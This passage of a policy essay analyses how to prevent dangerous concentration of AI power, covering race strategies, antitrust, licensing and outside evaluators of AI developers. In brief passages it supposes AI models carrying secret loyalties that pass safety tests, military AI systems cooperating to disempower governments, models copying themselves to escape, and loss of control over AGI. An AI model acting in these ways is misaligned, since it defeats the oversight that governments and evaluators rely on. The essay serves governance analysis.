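In 2024 Amodei proposed an "entente" strategy for dealing with such rivals. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, develop AI quickly and keep key resources from its adversaries. It would use the resulting lead to gain military superiority, while offering a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the coalition's opponents would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the contest and accepting the same bargain.

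The argument for a democracy seeking a decisive advantage through transformative AI is strongest for someone who believes that an authoritarian state would otherwise gain one first and never face another election or a stronger rival. A democracy with the same lead would still have courts, an opposition and a free press. If somebody is going to have a decisive advantage, it seems better that the public can vote them out.

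Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who works on AI safety, replied in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) that the plan would start a "suicide race". He thinks both sides would lose, unlike in an ordinary arms race, because people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He argues that if the West scales up quickly, China almost certainly will too, and both will neglect safety to stay ahead. The winner would then have built an AGI that takes power from every government, including the winner's own.

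One reader of Tegmark's essay identified the main crux as whether losing control of AI is more likely, or worse, than permanent authoritarian rule. Some invented numbers show how much depends on it. Suppose that without a race there is a 10% chance of losing control and, if that doesn't happen, a 50% chance of lasting authoritarian rule. The total risk of disaster is 55%. Suppose that racing raises the first chance to 30% and cuts the second to 20%. The total falls to 44%, so racing looks better. But if losing control would be twice as bad as authoritarian rule, the weighted totals are

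$$2(0.1) + 0.9(0.5) = 0.65 \quad \text{and} \quad 2(0.3) + 0.7(0.2) = 0.74,$$

and racing looks worse. People who agree about China can therefore disagree about the strategy because they disagree about how hard AI is to control. The swarm that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 supports Tegmark's view that developers do not fully control even their current systems, though it doesn't prove that they never will.

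Tegmark proposes that each country set safety standards for AI, as it does for medicines and aircraft. Companies could sell "tool AI", which people can control and which helps with particular goals, but could not build AGI until they had shown numerically that it was safe, much as jet engine makers must show a failure rate below 0.0001% per hour. He thinks China and the United States would each do this out of self-interest, without having to trust the other, and could then press other countries to follow. This works only if both governments believe they would lose control of AGI. A leader who thinks their own engineers can control it, or who suspects the other country of building it in secret, still has a reason to race.

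The entente strategy also has problems that don't depend on how dangerous AI is. The coalition promises to share the benefits once it is too strong for anyone to enforce that promise, which is the power shift problem that Patell and Guest describe. It would also offer the benefits in exchange for political support, so a country that disagreed with it could get nothing. And a coalition of democracies is only as trustworthy as the government that holds the most capable systems, which could change at the next election or stop being fully democratic, as happened in Venezuela. Amodei recognises this danger. In January 2026 he called for a "hard line against AI abuses within democracies", and his company's dispute with the Pentagon began when it tried to draw such a line.

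A coalition that wanted outsiders to believe its promise to share the benefits of AI could start sharing them before it had won, or give other countries some power over its chips. Amodei's 2026 plan does more than the entente strategy to answer Tegmark's objection, because it would slow development and seek verifiable agreements with authoritarian governments. Democracies would still coordinate first under this plan.

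### Why secrecy protects states from judgement

Scholars disagree about whether anyone can know a state's intentions, and military secrecy makes them harder to judge. When a company doesn't disclose a powerful system, that is some evidence that it seeks control, because companies that seek broad benefit often disclose theirs. Suppose 60% of benefit-seeking companies would disclose such a system, but only 30% of control-seeking ones would. A legislator who saw a 30% chance that a company sought control would then raise her estimate to about 43% if it stayed silent. Silence about a military programme is much weaker evidence, because even well-meaning governments rarely describe their weapons. If the disclosure rates were 5% and 2%, silence would raise her estimate from 30% to only about 31%.

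Governments also have more ways to keep secrets. A developer's employee who speaks out may lose his job and shares, but an official who reveals classified information can go to prison. A listed company has to describe its risks to investors. Even a supplier may not know what the state is doing with its product. For example, the government version of Claude records a risk score for each request, but Anthropic cannot see the scores.

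Courts also give governments more benefit of the doubt. In April, when the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation of Anthropic, it weighed financial harm to one company against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a war. Judges may be right to hesitate, since they know less than generals about what an army needs. But a leader who wanted to escape scrutiny could also cite military need, and the court and the public would struggle to detect the abuse.

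A state is also less unified than most companies. While Hegseth was banning Anthropic, his Department was still negotiating with it, and officials later discussed using its Mythos model. Someone who saw only the ban and someone who saw only the negotiations would have drawn opposite conclusions about what the government wanted.

Democracies have one advantage over companies here, because people outside the executive can force it to explain itself. The public can read the emails between Amodei and Michael because Anthropic was able to sue, and a judge could compare the Department's stated reasons with what its officials had written at the time. Outsiders who want to know whether a government is starting to seek control should therefore watch how it treats the courts, legislators and inspectors who can still demand its records.

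## Antitrust as a limit on control

A legislator who can't tell whether a company's leaders seek control could try to ensure that they always face competitors strong enough to resist them. Antitrust law, which most countries call competition law, protects that kind of rivalry and largely ignores motive. To win a monopoly case, a government has to prove what a company did and how that affected competition.

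### What competition law can reach

American antitrust law has two main rules besides its ban on cartels, which makes pacing agreements legally risky. Section 2 of the Sherman Act forbids a company from gaining or keeping a monopoly by shutting out rivals, for example by paying phone makers not to promote rivals' products. Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids mergers and share purchases, even of minority stakes, that may substantially lessen competition. The European Union and the United Kingdom have similar rules.

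None of these rules stops a company from winning with a better product. Google relies on this in its appeal against a ruling that it illegally monopolised online search, telling the court that it had "prevailed in the marketplace fair and square", according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026). A developer that pulled far ahead because AI was doing its research could make the same claim, and it might be true.

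Antitrust law would not normally require the company to share that AI either. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court affirmed that even a monopolist is generally free to choose whom it deals with. Cotra's proposal that companies sell whatever models they use internally would therefore probably need a new law.

### The ties between developers and cloud companies

AI developers need enormous computing power, which cloud companies sell. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) examined three of the resulting deals. Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic, and Google had invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic.

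Much of this money went back to the investors. Anthropic committed to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud services and $3 billion on Google's. The FTC's staff call this circular spending. One cloud company noted internally that it could rent the same machines to others or use them itself if its partner ran out of money, so it was risking less than the headline figure.

The cloud companies also gained some influence over the developers. At least one was entitled to advance notice of important decisions. Another's contract required the developer to offer its models on that company's cloud as soon as the developer sold them directly. This resembles Cotra's rule, except that it covers only models the developer has decided to sell. Some partners could also use the developer's intellectual property. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, "we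 have all of the rights to continue the innovation". Where such rights let an investor carry on without the founder, they shift power from the founder to the investor.

Leaving such a partner is slow. OpenAI agreed to move to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019, and its public code suggests it was still moving 17 months later. Other developers may suffer too. One cloud company wrote in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed short bursts of computing power.

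The FTC's staff did not assess whether any of this was illegal, and said they would need evidence from other companies to judge the effect on competition. Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chair later that month, partly dissented from the report's release in his *Concurring and Dissenting Statement* (2025). His fellow Republican commissioner Melissa Holyoak objected to the section on how the partnerships might affect competition. Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) said it was uncertain how much the report would matter under the new administration.

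The FTC is not known to have sued over any of the three partnerships. It has continued a wider investigation of Microsoft that began in 2024. News Ghana's *US Regulators Intensify Microsoft Antitrust Probe Over Cloud Practices* reports that the agency demanded information from at least six of Microsoft's competitors, partly about whether its licences make Windows and Office more expensive to use on rival clouds. About a third of an earlier set of questions concerned AI, including whether investing in OpenAI had led Microsoft to abandon competing projects of its own. Sophia reports in *FTC ramps up scrutiny of Microsoft over AI, cloud practices, questions rivals* that the agency also wants to know how Microsoft bundles AI with its other software. The FTC confirmed in September 2026 that it is separately investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, but over consumer risks rather than competition (Associated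 Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026)).

European regulators have found that such partnerships fit merger law poorly. The European Commission concluded in 2024 that Microsoft had not acquired control of OpenAI. In March 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, but that this had not grown into control, so there was no new merger to review. Since then the Commission has opened investigations into Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services and into whether Meta was shutting rival AI assistants out of WhatsApp. The Commission's draft merger guidelines give more weight to the benefits that companies claim for a deal, according to Law360's *EU Merger Overhaul Gives New Weight To Deal Efficiencies*.

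Sharma (2026), in *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays*, wants enforcers to unwind the cloud companies' stakes. Microsoft still owns roughly 27% of OpenAI and can use OpenAI's intellectual property until 2032. In emails disclosed in Musk's lawsuit, Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, worried that OpenAI would "ditch Azure for AWS" (leave Microsoft's cloud for Amazon's). The emails could support a case that Microsoft invested partly to keep a rival from getting OpenAI's business, though any supplier would worry about losing a large customer.

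Unwinding cloud companies' stakes in AI developers would make the developers more independent of those companies, but it would not make the developers' leaders easier to overrule. For example, if Amazon and Google sold all their Anthropic shares, Anthropic's founders would still hold 50.1% of the general shareholder vote.

### Measuring concentration

Enforcers measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the companies' percentage market shares. It can run from near zero to 10,000, where one company makes every sale. If four AI developers have shares of 35, 30, 20 and 15%, the index is

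$$35^2 + 30^2 + 20^2 + 15^2 = 2{,}750.$$

A merger of the two smallest would create a second company with 35% and raise the index by $2 \times 20 \times 15 = 600$, to 3,350.

Under the 2023 American merger guidelines, which Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) still treats as current, enforcers presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 points and leaves either the index above 1,800 or the merged company with more than 30% of the market. They would presume the merger in this example harmful under either test.

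The companies could still try to rebut the presumption. If one was failing, it could argue that closing would leave its customers worse off. It would have to show that it probably couldn't meet its debts or survive a bankruptcy, and that it had looked for a buyer who would do less harm to competition. That defence may matter in AI, because a developer that can't afford the next generation of models may look for a richer rival to buy it.

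Some deals bring companies together without a formal merger. In 2024 the heads of the AI start-ups Inflection, Adept and Character.AI moved to senior jobs at Microsoft, Amazon and Google as part of larger transactions. Mondaq's *Merger Enforcement Under Trump 2.0* says that American enforcers are considering new reporting rules for such deals, because companies may structure them to avoid notifying the government. But in February 2026 a federal judge struck down a more detailed merger notification form, partly because the FTC couldn't name a past illegal merger that the form would have caught (Mondaq's *Recent Developments In U.S. Merger Enforcement* (2026)).

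### A lead that does not show up in sales

The index measures what companies sell, so it can miss the kind of lead that matters most for control. If the developer with 15% of the market automated its research and kept the resulting model for its own use, its sales would not change and the index would stay at 2,750. An inspector who could measure each company's share of the industry's AI research might find a split of 80, 10, 6 and 4%, which gives an index of 6,552.

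The sales index would be even more misleading if the same company then stopped selling altogether. The other three would divide the market, and the index would rise to about 3,495. Enforcers would therefore worry about the weaker companies, while the strongest would no longer appear in their figures.

Shared ownership and common suppliers cause similar problems. The index counts Google and Anthropic as separate competitors even though Google owns part of Anthropic. An index of developers also doesn't measure concentration in the market for the chips they all need. By Stead and Hobbs' figures, Nvidia alone had 83% of that market by value, so the index for chips was at least 6,889.

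Enforcers already look at more than prices, and guidelines could direct them to consider innovation and internal capability as well as sales. But they would still need a merger or exclusionary conduct to challenge, and a company that gains its lead through its own development may have neither merged nor excluded competitors.

### Whether courts act in time

The government's case against Google over search is a useful test because the government won. Nylen reports in *Google to appeal U.S. court ruling of illegal monopoly in search* that Google was paying more than $20 billion a year to be the default search engine on other companies' devices.

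| Event | Date | Years since filing |
|---|---|---|
| The Justice Department sues | October 2020 | 0 |
| The trial begins | September 2023 | 2.9 |
| Judge Amit Mehta finds an illegal monopoly | August 2024 | 3.8 |
| He decides the remedies | September 2025 | 4.9 |
| The remedies take effect | February 2026 | 5.3 |
| The appeals court hears arguments | January 2027 | About 6.2 |

Mehta required Google to share some search data with competitors, but by May 2026 it had not yet had to share any. Koenig (2026) reports in *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays* that by the end of October Mehta was worried that the remedies still weren't ready. Perlman (2026) gives the date of the appeal in *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*.

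The leading AI model has recently kept its lead for a median of seven weeks. The Google case took about 28 times as long to go from filing to a finding that Google had broken the law. If AI begins to accelerate its own development, a court that took that long would rule after the lead had either long since vanished or become impossible to undo.

The remedies in the case already cover AI, though. Mehta banned exclusive distribution deals for Google's AI products as well as its search engine (Verdict's *US government appeals remedy in Google search antitrust case*), so Google cannot use such deals to give its chatbot the same protection. AI developers may also receive some of Google's search results. Google objects that their products "did not even exist" during the period the case covered. *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results* (Koenig, 2026) reports that a technical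 committee overseeing the remedies thinks the results can be shared while still preventing developers from using them to ground their models' answers.

Judges have been reluctant to break Google up. Mehta refused to make it sell its Chrome browser. In September 2026 another judge ordered Google to open up its advertising technology but also refused a breakup (Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*). The state governments that joined the search case want the appeals court to forbid Google from paying for default placement. They argue that Google can otherwise buy the same positions with money it made by breaking the law (Dreid (2026), *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). An AI developer could similarly keep a stronger model built with the proceeds of illegal conduct, because a court can't easily erase what researchers and machines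 have learned.

Merger law can work faster because companies must notify the government of large deals and wait before completing them. Courts can also issue temporary orders. Neither helps much against a company that grows by using its own AI.

### Rules written in advance

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the American law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman propose going beyond case-by-case enforcement. They draw on how governments have regulated railways, telephone networks and electricity, where a few suppliers controlled something everyone else needed. They treat AI as a stack of layers, from chips through cloud computing and models to applications.

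Separating the layers would bar a company that dominates one layer from owning businesses in another. Cloud companies then couldn't favour their own models when computing power was scarce. The Open Markets Institute, an American group that campaigns against monopolies, has also called for separating cloud computing from the largest technology companies. Google would have to separate the most businesses, because it designs chips, runs a cloud and builds models. It could object that designing these together makes its AI cheaper and better, and integrated companies often do have these advantages.

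Under an equal-access rule, a cloud company would have to serve all developers on the same terms. This would help a start-up whose supplier had invested in its rival. But equal prices don't determine who gets chips when there aren't enough, and a regulator who allocated them would have a good deal of power over developers. A careless developer could also invoke the rule, so a government would need separate safety conditions.

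Interoperability, which lets customers combine or switch between different companies' products, matters most for personal AI agents. *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026) discusses an Open Markets Institute report on assistants that shop, book travel and choose news for their users. Google's assistant can draw on 29 of its own products and Microsoft's on 18. A company that dominated this market could charge merchants high commissions or steer what its users learn about politics. If people could move an assistant's memory and permissions to a competitor, they could leave a company that treated them badly. That would weaken a company's hold over the public, but a company could comply with interoperability rules and still keep a much stronger model for its own use.

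The remaining proposal is a public alternative, such as computing power that a government owns and offers to universities and small companies. More people could then build and test AI without permission from a cloud company. A public system that answered only to the president would bring back the dangers of government control, so who runs the system matters more than public ownership.

These rules would work faster than a monopoly case because companies would have to follow them before anyone proved harm. They would also give more discretion to officials, some of whom may seek control themselves. Gail Slater, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division, left in February 2026 after reported clashes with her superiors. According to Mondaq, the White House was likely to be closely involved in major cases afterwards. A president could threaten to break up a developer unless it gave him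 more obedient AI, or protect a developer that had already done so. States and private companies can also bring antitrust cases, which gives the public some protection if federal officials become reluctant to act.

### Several competitors or one supervised project

Even perfect enforcement would help only if competition makes domination less likely without making AI much more dangerous.

Several equally capable developers could restrain one another. For example, police or soldiers who suspected Claude could investigate it with a rival's equally strong system, and Anthropic's staff and customers could move to a rival. A plotter would also have trouble putting a secret loyalty into every supplier's models.

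This protection is weaker if the suppliers' systems fail in the same way, and Cotra points out that developers are likely to train them by broadly similar methods. If the AI systems running the American and Chinese armed forces both had bad aims, they might cooperate to disempower both governments, even if those aims differed. Human leaders can also remove the protection. If four developers all accept the same government's orders, that government can use them as it would use a single developer.

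The main argument against equal competitors, as Cotra notes, is that they have less time for safety. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, restates an older result from game theory in which a larger number of players makes the problem worse. Let everyone's restraint together be worth $B$ to each of $N$ equal companies, and let each contribute an equal part of it. A company that slows down at a cost of $c$ gets back only $B/N$ from its own restraint, so it slows down only if

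$$\frac{B}{N} > c.$$

With $B = 12$ and $c = 4$, each of two companies gets back 6, which is more than $c$, so both slow down. Each of four companies gets back only 3, which is less than $c$, so all four race, although each would be better off by 8 if they all slowed down. On this argument, an enforcer who split two cautious developers into four could start a race.

Real companies can do better than this because they deal with each other repeatedly. Dasdan acknowledges that this can sustain cooperation if the players are patient, can see what the others do and expect to keep meeting. But he thinks these conditions don't hold in AI, and that coordination there is far harder than it was for nuclear weapons. His paper is preliminary and has one author. The pauses by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 show that competition doesn't rule out all restraint, and evaluators inside several companies could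 make restraint more visible. Customers also give companies a reason to fix unreliable agents, but much less reason to reduce dangers that would fall mostly on other people.

A single supervised project would remove the race between domestic developers. Its managers could delay a model for a year without losing customers to a competitor, and inspectors would have only one organisation to watch. But the project would also create the exclusive access that Forethought warns about. Its supervisors would have no comparable project to check its claims against, and most of the experts able to challenge its results might work for it. Foreign governments might treat a national project as a bid for dominance and speed up their own projects.

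Which arrangement is safer depends largely on the quality of the supervision. As an illustration, give each of four companies an independent 3% chance of causing a catastrophe, and put the chance that one of them seizes lasting control at 3%. The total risk is

$$1 - 0.97^4 \times 0.97 \approx 0.14.$$

A single project that does the most advanced work but can take its time might have a 5% chance of catastrophe. It would then be safer than four separate companies only if the chance that someone uses it to seize control is below about 10%. That threshold rises to about 17% if racing raises each company's chance of catastrophe from 3% to 5%. The companies' risks probably aren't independent, though. If all four would make the same mistake, their combined risk is no higher than one company's, and the case for merging them is much weaker.

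Supervisors who report only to the head of state do little to lower the chance that he will seize control. For a single project to be safer than several companies, people he can't dismiss would need access to its systems and the power to stop its work, and opposition legislators would need to know enough about it to object. A government that can't arrange this for several private developers is unlikely to arrange it for its own project.

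A government can also reverse a choice to allow competition more easily than a choice to start a single project. If competition becomes reckless, the government can still merge the developers or impose common limits on them. If it starts with a single project and the supervision fails, it will have to break up an organisation whose leaders may by then have the most capable AI in the country and good reasons to keep it.

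## Licensing and outside oversight

Antitrust law can do little about a company that pulls ahead with AI it built itself. A licensing law could do more, because the government could refuse or withdraw permission without first proving harm to competitors. Airlines, drug makers and nuclear power stations already need such permission. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes treating the most capable AI models the way the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) treats aircraft, which must pass technical tests before they carry passengers.

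### How a licence would work

A licensing law has to define who needs a licence. Many proposals use the computing power that went into training a model, which a developer can estimate before it starts. For language models, a common approximation is

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts, and $D$ is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. A model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens takes about $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ operations, just above the threshold of $10^{26}$ in several American rules.

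A licensing threshold based on computing power goes out of date. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, after three years a developer could match a model at the threshold with about one twenty-third of the computing power, and would not need a licence.

A law could instead require a licence for any model with a specified dangerous ability, but a developer might have to build the model to find out whether it needed a licence. A revenue threshold is easier to check and spares small firms but, like one based on market share, it can miss a company that keeps its best AI for its own use.

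The applicant then has to supply evidence. Amodei wants a qualified third party to test each model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. A model with a secret loyalty to its developer's chief executive might pass all four tests. A government worried about developers seeking control would also need to see training records and know who can use the model without its safeguards.

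A government agency could judge the evidence itself, or it could authorise private organisations to do so and inspect them. Aviation has tried a version of the second approach, with mixed results. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

A licence can also carry ongoing conditions. Amodei's conditions include strong protection for model weights, regular attempts to break through the company's defences, and prompt reports of safety incidents. Forethought's rule that no single executive should be able to alter a model could be another.

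Finally, the government needs a way to withdraw permission. Amodei would let it block or reverse a release. Reversing a release stops sales, but the developer could keep using the model internally unless the licence covered that too, and nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

A president could use the threat of withdrawing a licence, like the threat of an antitrust case, to get more obedient AI. Judge Lin's finding that officials punished Anthropic for its public criticism makes this a practical concern. Amodei would limit this power to his four risks and add protections against political favouritism. Those protections would matter most if a court could enforce them before a developer had to give in or close.

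### From the 2023 proposals to the FRONTIER Act

Altman recommended a licensing agency to the Senate in May 2023 and said it should be able to revoke licences. He also wanted independent audits and tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape. Christina Montgomery of IBM, testifying beside him, preferred to regulate particular uses of AI.

That July, *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung and colleagues, described three parts of a regulatory system: a process for setting safety standards, a duty to register and report, and a way to enforce the standards. It presented licensing as one possible means of enforcement and warned about regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the firms they are meant to restrain. Some of its authors worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

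In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework for an independent body to license advanced general-purpose models and AI for risky uses such as facial recognition. Developers would have had to test models before release and report harmful incidents, and the body's staff would have followed conflict-of-interest rules.

Congress enacted none of this. By May 2025 Altman was telling senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead. His change of position is weak evidence about his aims, because any company, whatever its aims, finds licensing less attractive once it seems likely to restrict what the company can do.

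In June 2026, President Trump ordered a voluntary system that lets the government examine frontier models before release. According to the blog post *artificial intelligence policy* (2026), the order allows up to 30 days for the review and directs the National Security Agency to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability. The White House had cancelled an earlier signing ceremony after David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, reportedly warned that voluntary review could become mandatory. His concern was reasonable, because a company that skipped the review would look reckless if its model later caused harm.

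The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would license inspectors rather than developers. Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that its sponsors took it from a broader bill, the Great American AI Act. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a critical commentary by Amuse on X, describes how the July version would work. Large developers would publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit of whether they followed it. Very large developers would also have to hire a private verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the framework itself was good enough. The verifier would examine models a company used only internally as well as those it sold.

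The government could revoke the licence of a verifier that did poor work. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes this model, says competing verifiers could improve their methods faster than Congress could rewrite a law. But it also wants the government to be able to make a company fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, doubts that private audits are enough and wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models. Another July bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require certain developers to be able to shut their systems down, according to *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws* (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026). It would help to know who could order a shutdown, because the requirement would not constrain a chief executive who had sole control of the switch.

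China's registration system for public AI services resembles licensing. Under technical requirements from 2024, companies must prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. Regulators had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of that year, so compulsory registration can exist without reducing the market to a handful of firms. But developers that keep a model for their own research are exempt, so the system mainly controls what chatbots tell citizens and does little to prevent exclusive access.

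### Whether licences protect the companies that already have them

Goble (2026) argues in *AI Guardrails Aren't Just About Safety. They're About Who Gets to Decide* that an expensive regulatory system could restrain a giant company and also protect it from competitors. If complying costs $50 million a year, a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while a start-up with $50 million would spend all of it.

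The history of American airlines supports her worry. From 1938 to 1978, the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which companies could fly between states. Between 1950 and 1974, it received 79 applications from companies that wanted to start a scheduled airline and approved none.

Drug regulation had a less extreme effect. Thomas (1990) found in *Regulation and Firm Size* that stricter American rules badly damaged small companies' research productivity. Large companies lost much less, and their sales gains from weaker competition outweighed their research losses. Patients may also lose if safety reviews delay useful medicines. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) traces recurring complaints about this "drug lag" to rules Congress passed in 1962.

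Other evidence is less damning. New American banks almost disappeared after the 2008 financial crisis. The economists Adams and Gramlich estimated that at least three-quarters of the fall would have happened even without the regulatory changes that many people blamed, mainly because low interest rates and a weak economy made new banks unprofitable. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, showed that a drug regulator may approve established companies faster simply because it already knows them. An AI regulator might likewise approve Anthropic or OpenAI sooner than a newcomer without favouring either.

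The airline board's legal test helps explain its record. Applicants had to show that the public needed their service, so existing airlines could argue that the market was full. If an AI licence depended only on whether a model was safe, incumbents would have fewer grounds to oppose new applicants. They could still push for tests that suited their own methods, particularly if the regulator hired most of its experts from them.

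Proposals also exempt smaller firms. The FRONTIER Act's heaviest duties apply only to a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over three years, counting affiliates. A start-up would have years to grow before it needed a licensed verifier. But because a developer must meet both conditions, an extremely well-funded laboratory with little revenue could also be exempt. Someone trying to build transformative AI for his own use would run that kind of laboratory. Applying the duties to any developer that meets either condition would close this gap and still exempt almost every small firm.

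A shortage of verifiers could also keep competitors out. Amuse on X imagines a system with only three qualified verifiers and nine-month waits. The leading AI model has typically kept its position for seven weeks, so a delay that long could ruin a newcomer. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, report each year on whether there are enough verifiers and whether they are independent.

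The risk of capture is therefore a reason to design a licence carefully, but only a weak argument against licensing. In the airline case, officials could refuse safe competitors, and a law can deny them that power. A licensing system also does not have to favour a single winner. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, said that if there were an international AI project, she would want its governing body to contract with several competing developers.

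### Who chooses the overseer, and what it can do

Outsiders can also inspect a company that needs no licence. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that it matters a great deal who chooses and pays them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied factories that hired their own pollution auditors. These auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the factories reduced their pollution.

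The same problem could arise with AI verifiers. Suppose there are five, and each would independently reject a company's safety framework 70% of the time. A verifier assigned at random would approve it 30% of the time. If the company could quietly consult all five and hire the most lenient, the chance of at least one approval would be

$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 0.83.$$

The table compares several forms of oversight that don't depend on a licence.

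| Overseer | Who chooses and pays it | What it can see | What it may publish | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic chose it, and METR takes no payment | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see | Findings, with some redactions | Nothing |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Each company chooses, and the accord doesn't settle who pays | Enough to assess the company's controls | Left open | Nothing |
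| FTC | The president appoints its members and Congress funds it | Documents it can demand in an investigation | Complaints and reports, without trade secrets | Unfair or deceptive conduct, by order or through a court |
| New York's RAISE Act office | The state | Safety frameworks and incident reports | Yearly reports | Nothing directly, though the state can seek fines |
| European Commission | Public officials, paid by the EU | Documents and the model itself | Decisions, without trade secrets | Sale of a model in the EU |
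| A whistleblower | Nobody appoints or pays him | Whatever his job shows him | Legally protected reports, mainly to officials | Nothing |

Embedded evaluators have the closest view of a company. Amodei, quoted in Ball's (2026) *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, admits that Anthropic's own reports, however long, leave it "choosing what to include and omit". NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees received desks, company hardware and access to internal systems, but not customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the text.

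Anthropic plans three levels of access for outside evaluators. SecureBio, which is checking Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, is at the lowest level and needs permission to publish. The second level gives evaluators more information and lets them publish without permission. The third, which METR has, adds employee-like access. A company could therefore advertise several outside evaluators even if only one of them could publish bad news without its permission. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic also requires evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially. The rule is sensible, but Anthropic decides who meets it.

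Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, objects that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory, and that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Suppose a leader's improper use of AI left traces in 20 internal records, and the evaluators read a random 1% of all records. They would see at least one trace with probability

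$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 0.18.$$

If evaluators read 5%, the chance would be about 64%. A careful plotter would hide his traces, but evaluators could start with the accounts of people who can bypass the company's controls instead of reading at random.

Outside evaluators also need employees to talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't tell who is right. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would reduce that fear if the company promised in writing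 not to punish anyone for what they said.

### Voluntary promises and enforceable laws

The White House accord of 29 September extends a weaker form of this oversight to Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all three. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or prescribe a testing method.

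In the text reproduced in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026), the signatories said that codifying these steps "may make sense" as the technology develops. Until that happens, nobody can force a company to keep its word. The board committee is also a weak check at a company like Meta, where the chief executive has enough votes to choose the board. An observer can therefore learn very little from a company's decision to sign.

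The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns, as the talk of pacing did.

American states have gone further. According to Crowell & Moring, Illinois now requires safety audits, and new California laws create a process for validating AI auditors. Earlier versions of two California bills show what such a process can include. AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol with the state and barred them from some conflicts of interest. SB 813 would have let private bodies certify developers and given certified developers some protection against lawsuits. This protection would have encouraged companies to take part, but also to look for a lenient certifier, so the state would have had to supervise the certifiers closely.

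New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Courts can impose penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Those sums are trivial for a company worth over a trillion dollars, although a public lawsuit could do more damage. The law is useful mostly because of the deadline, since it is easier to prove that a developer reported late than that it had bad intentions.

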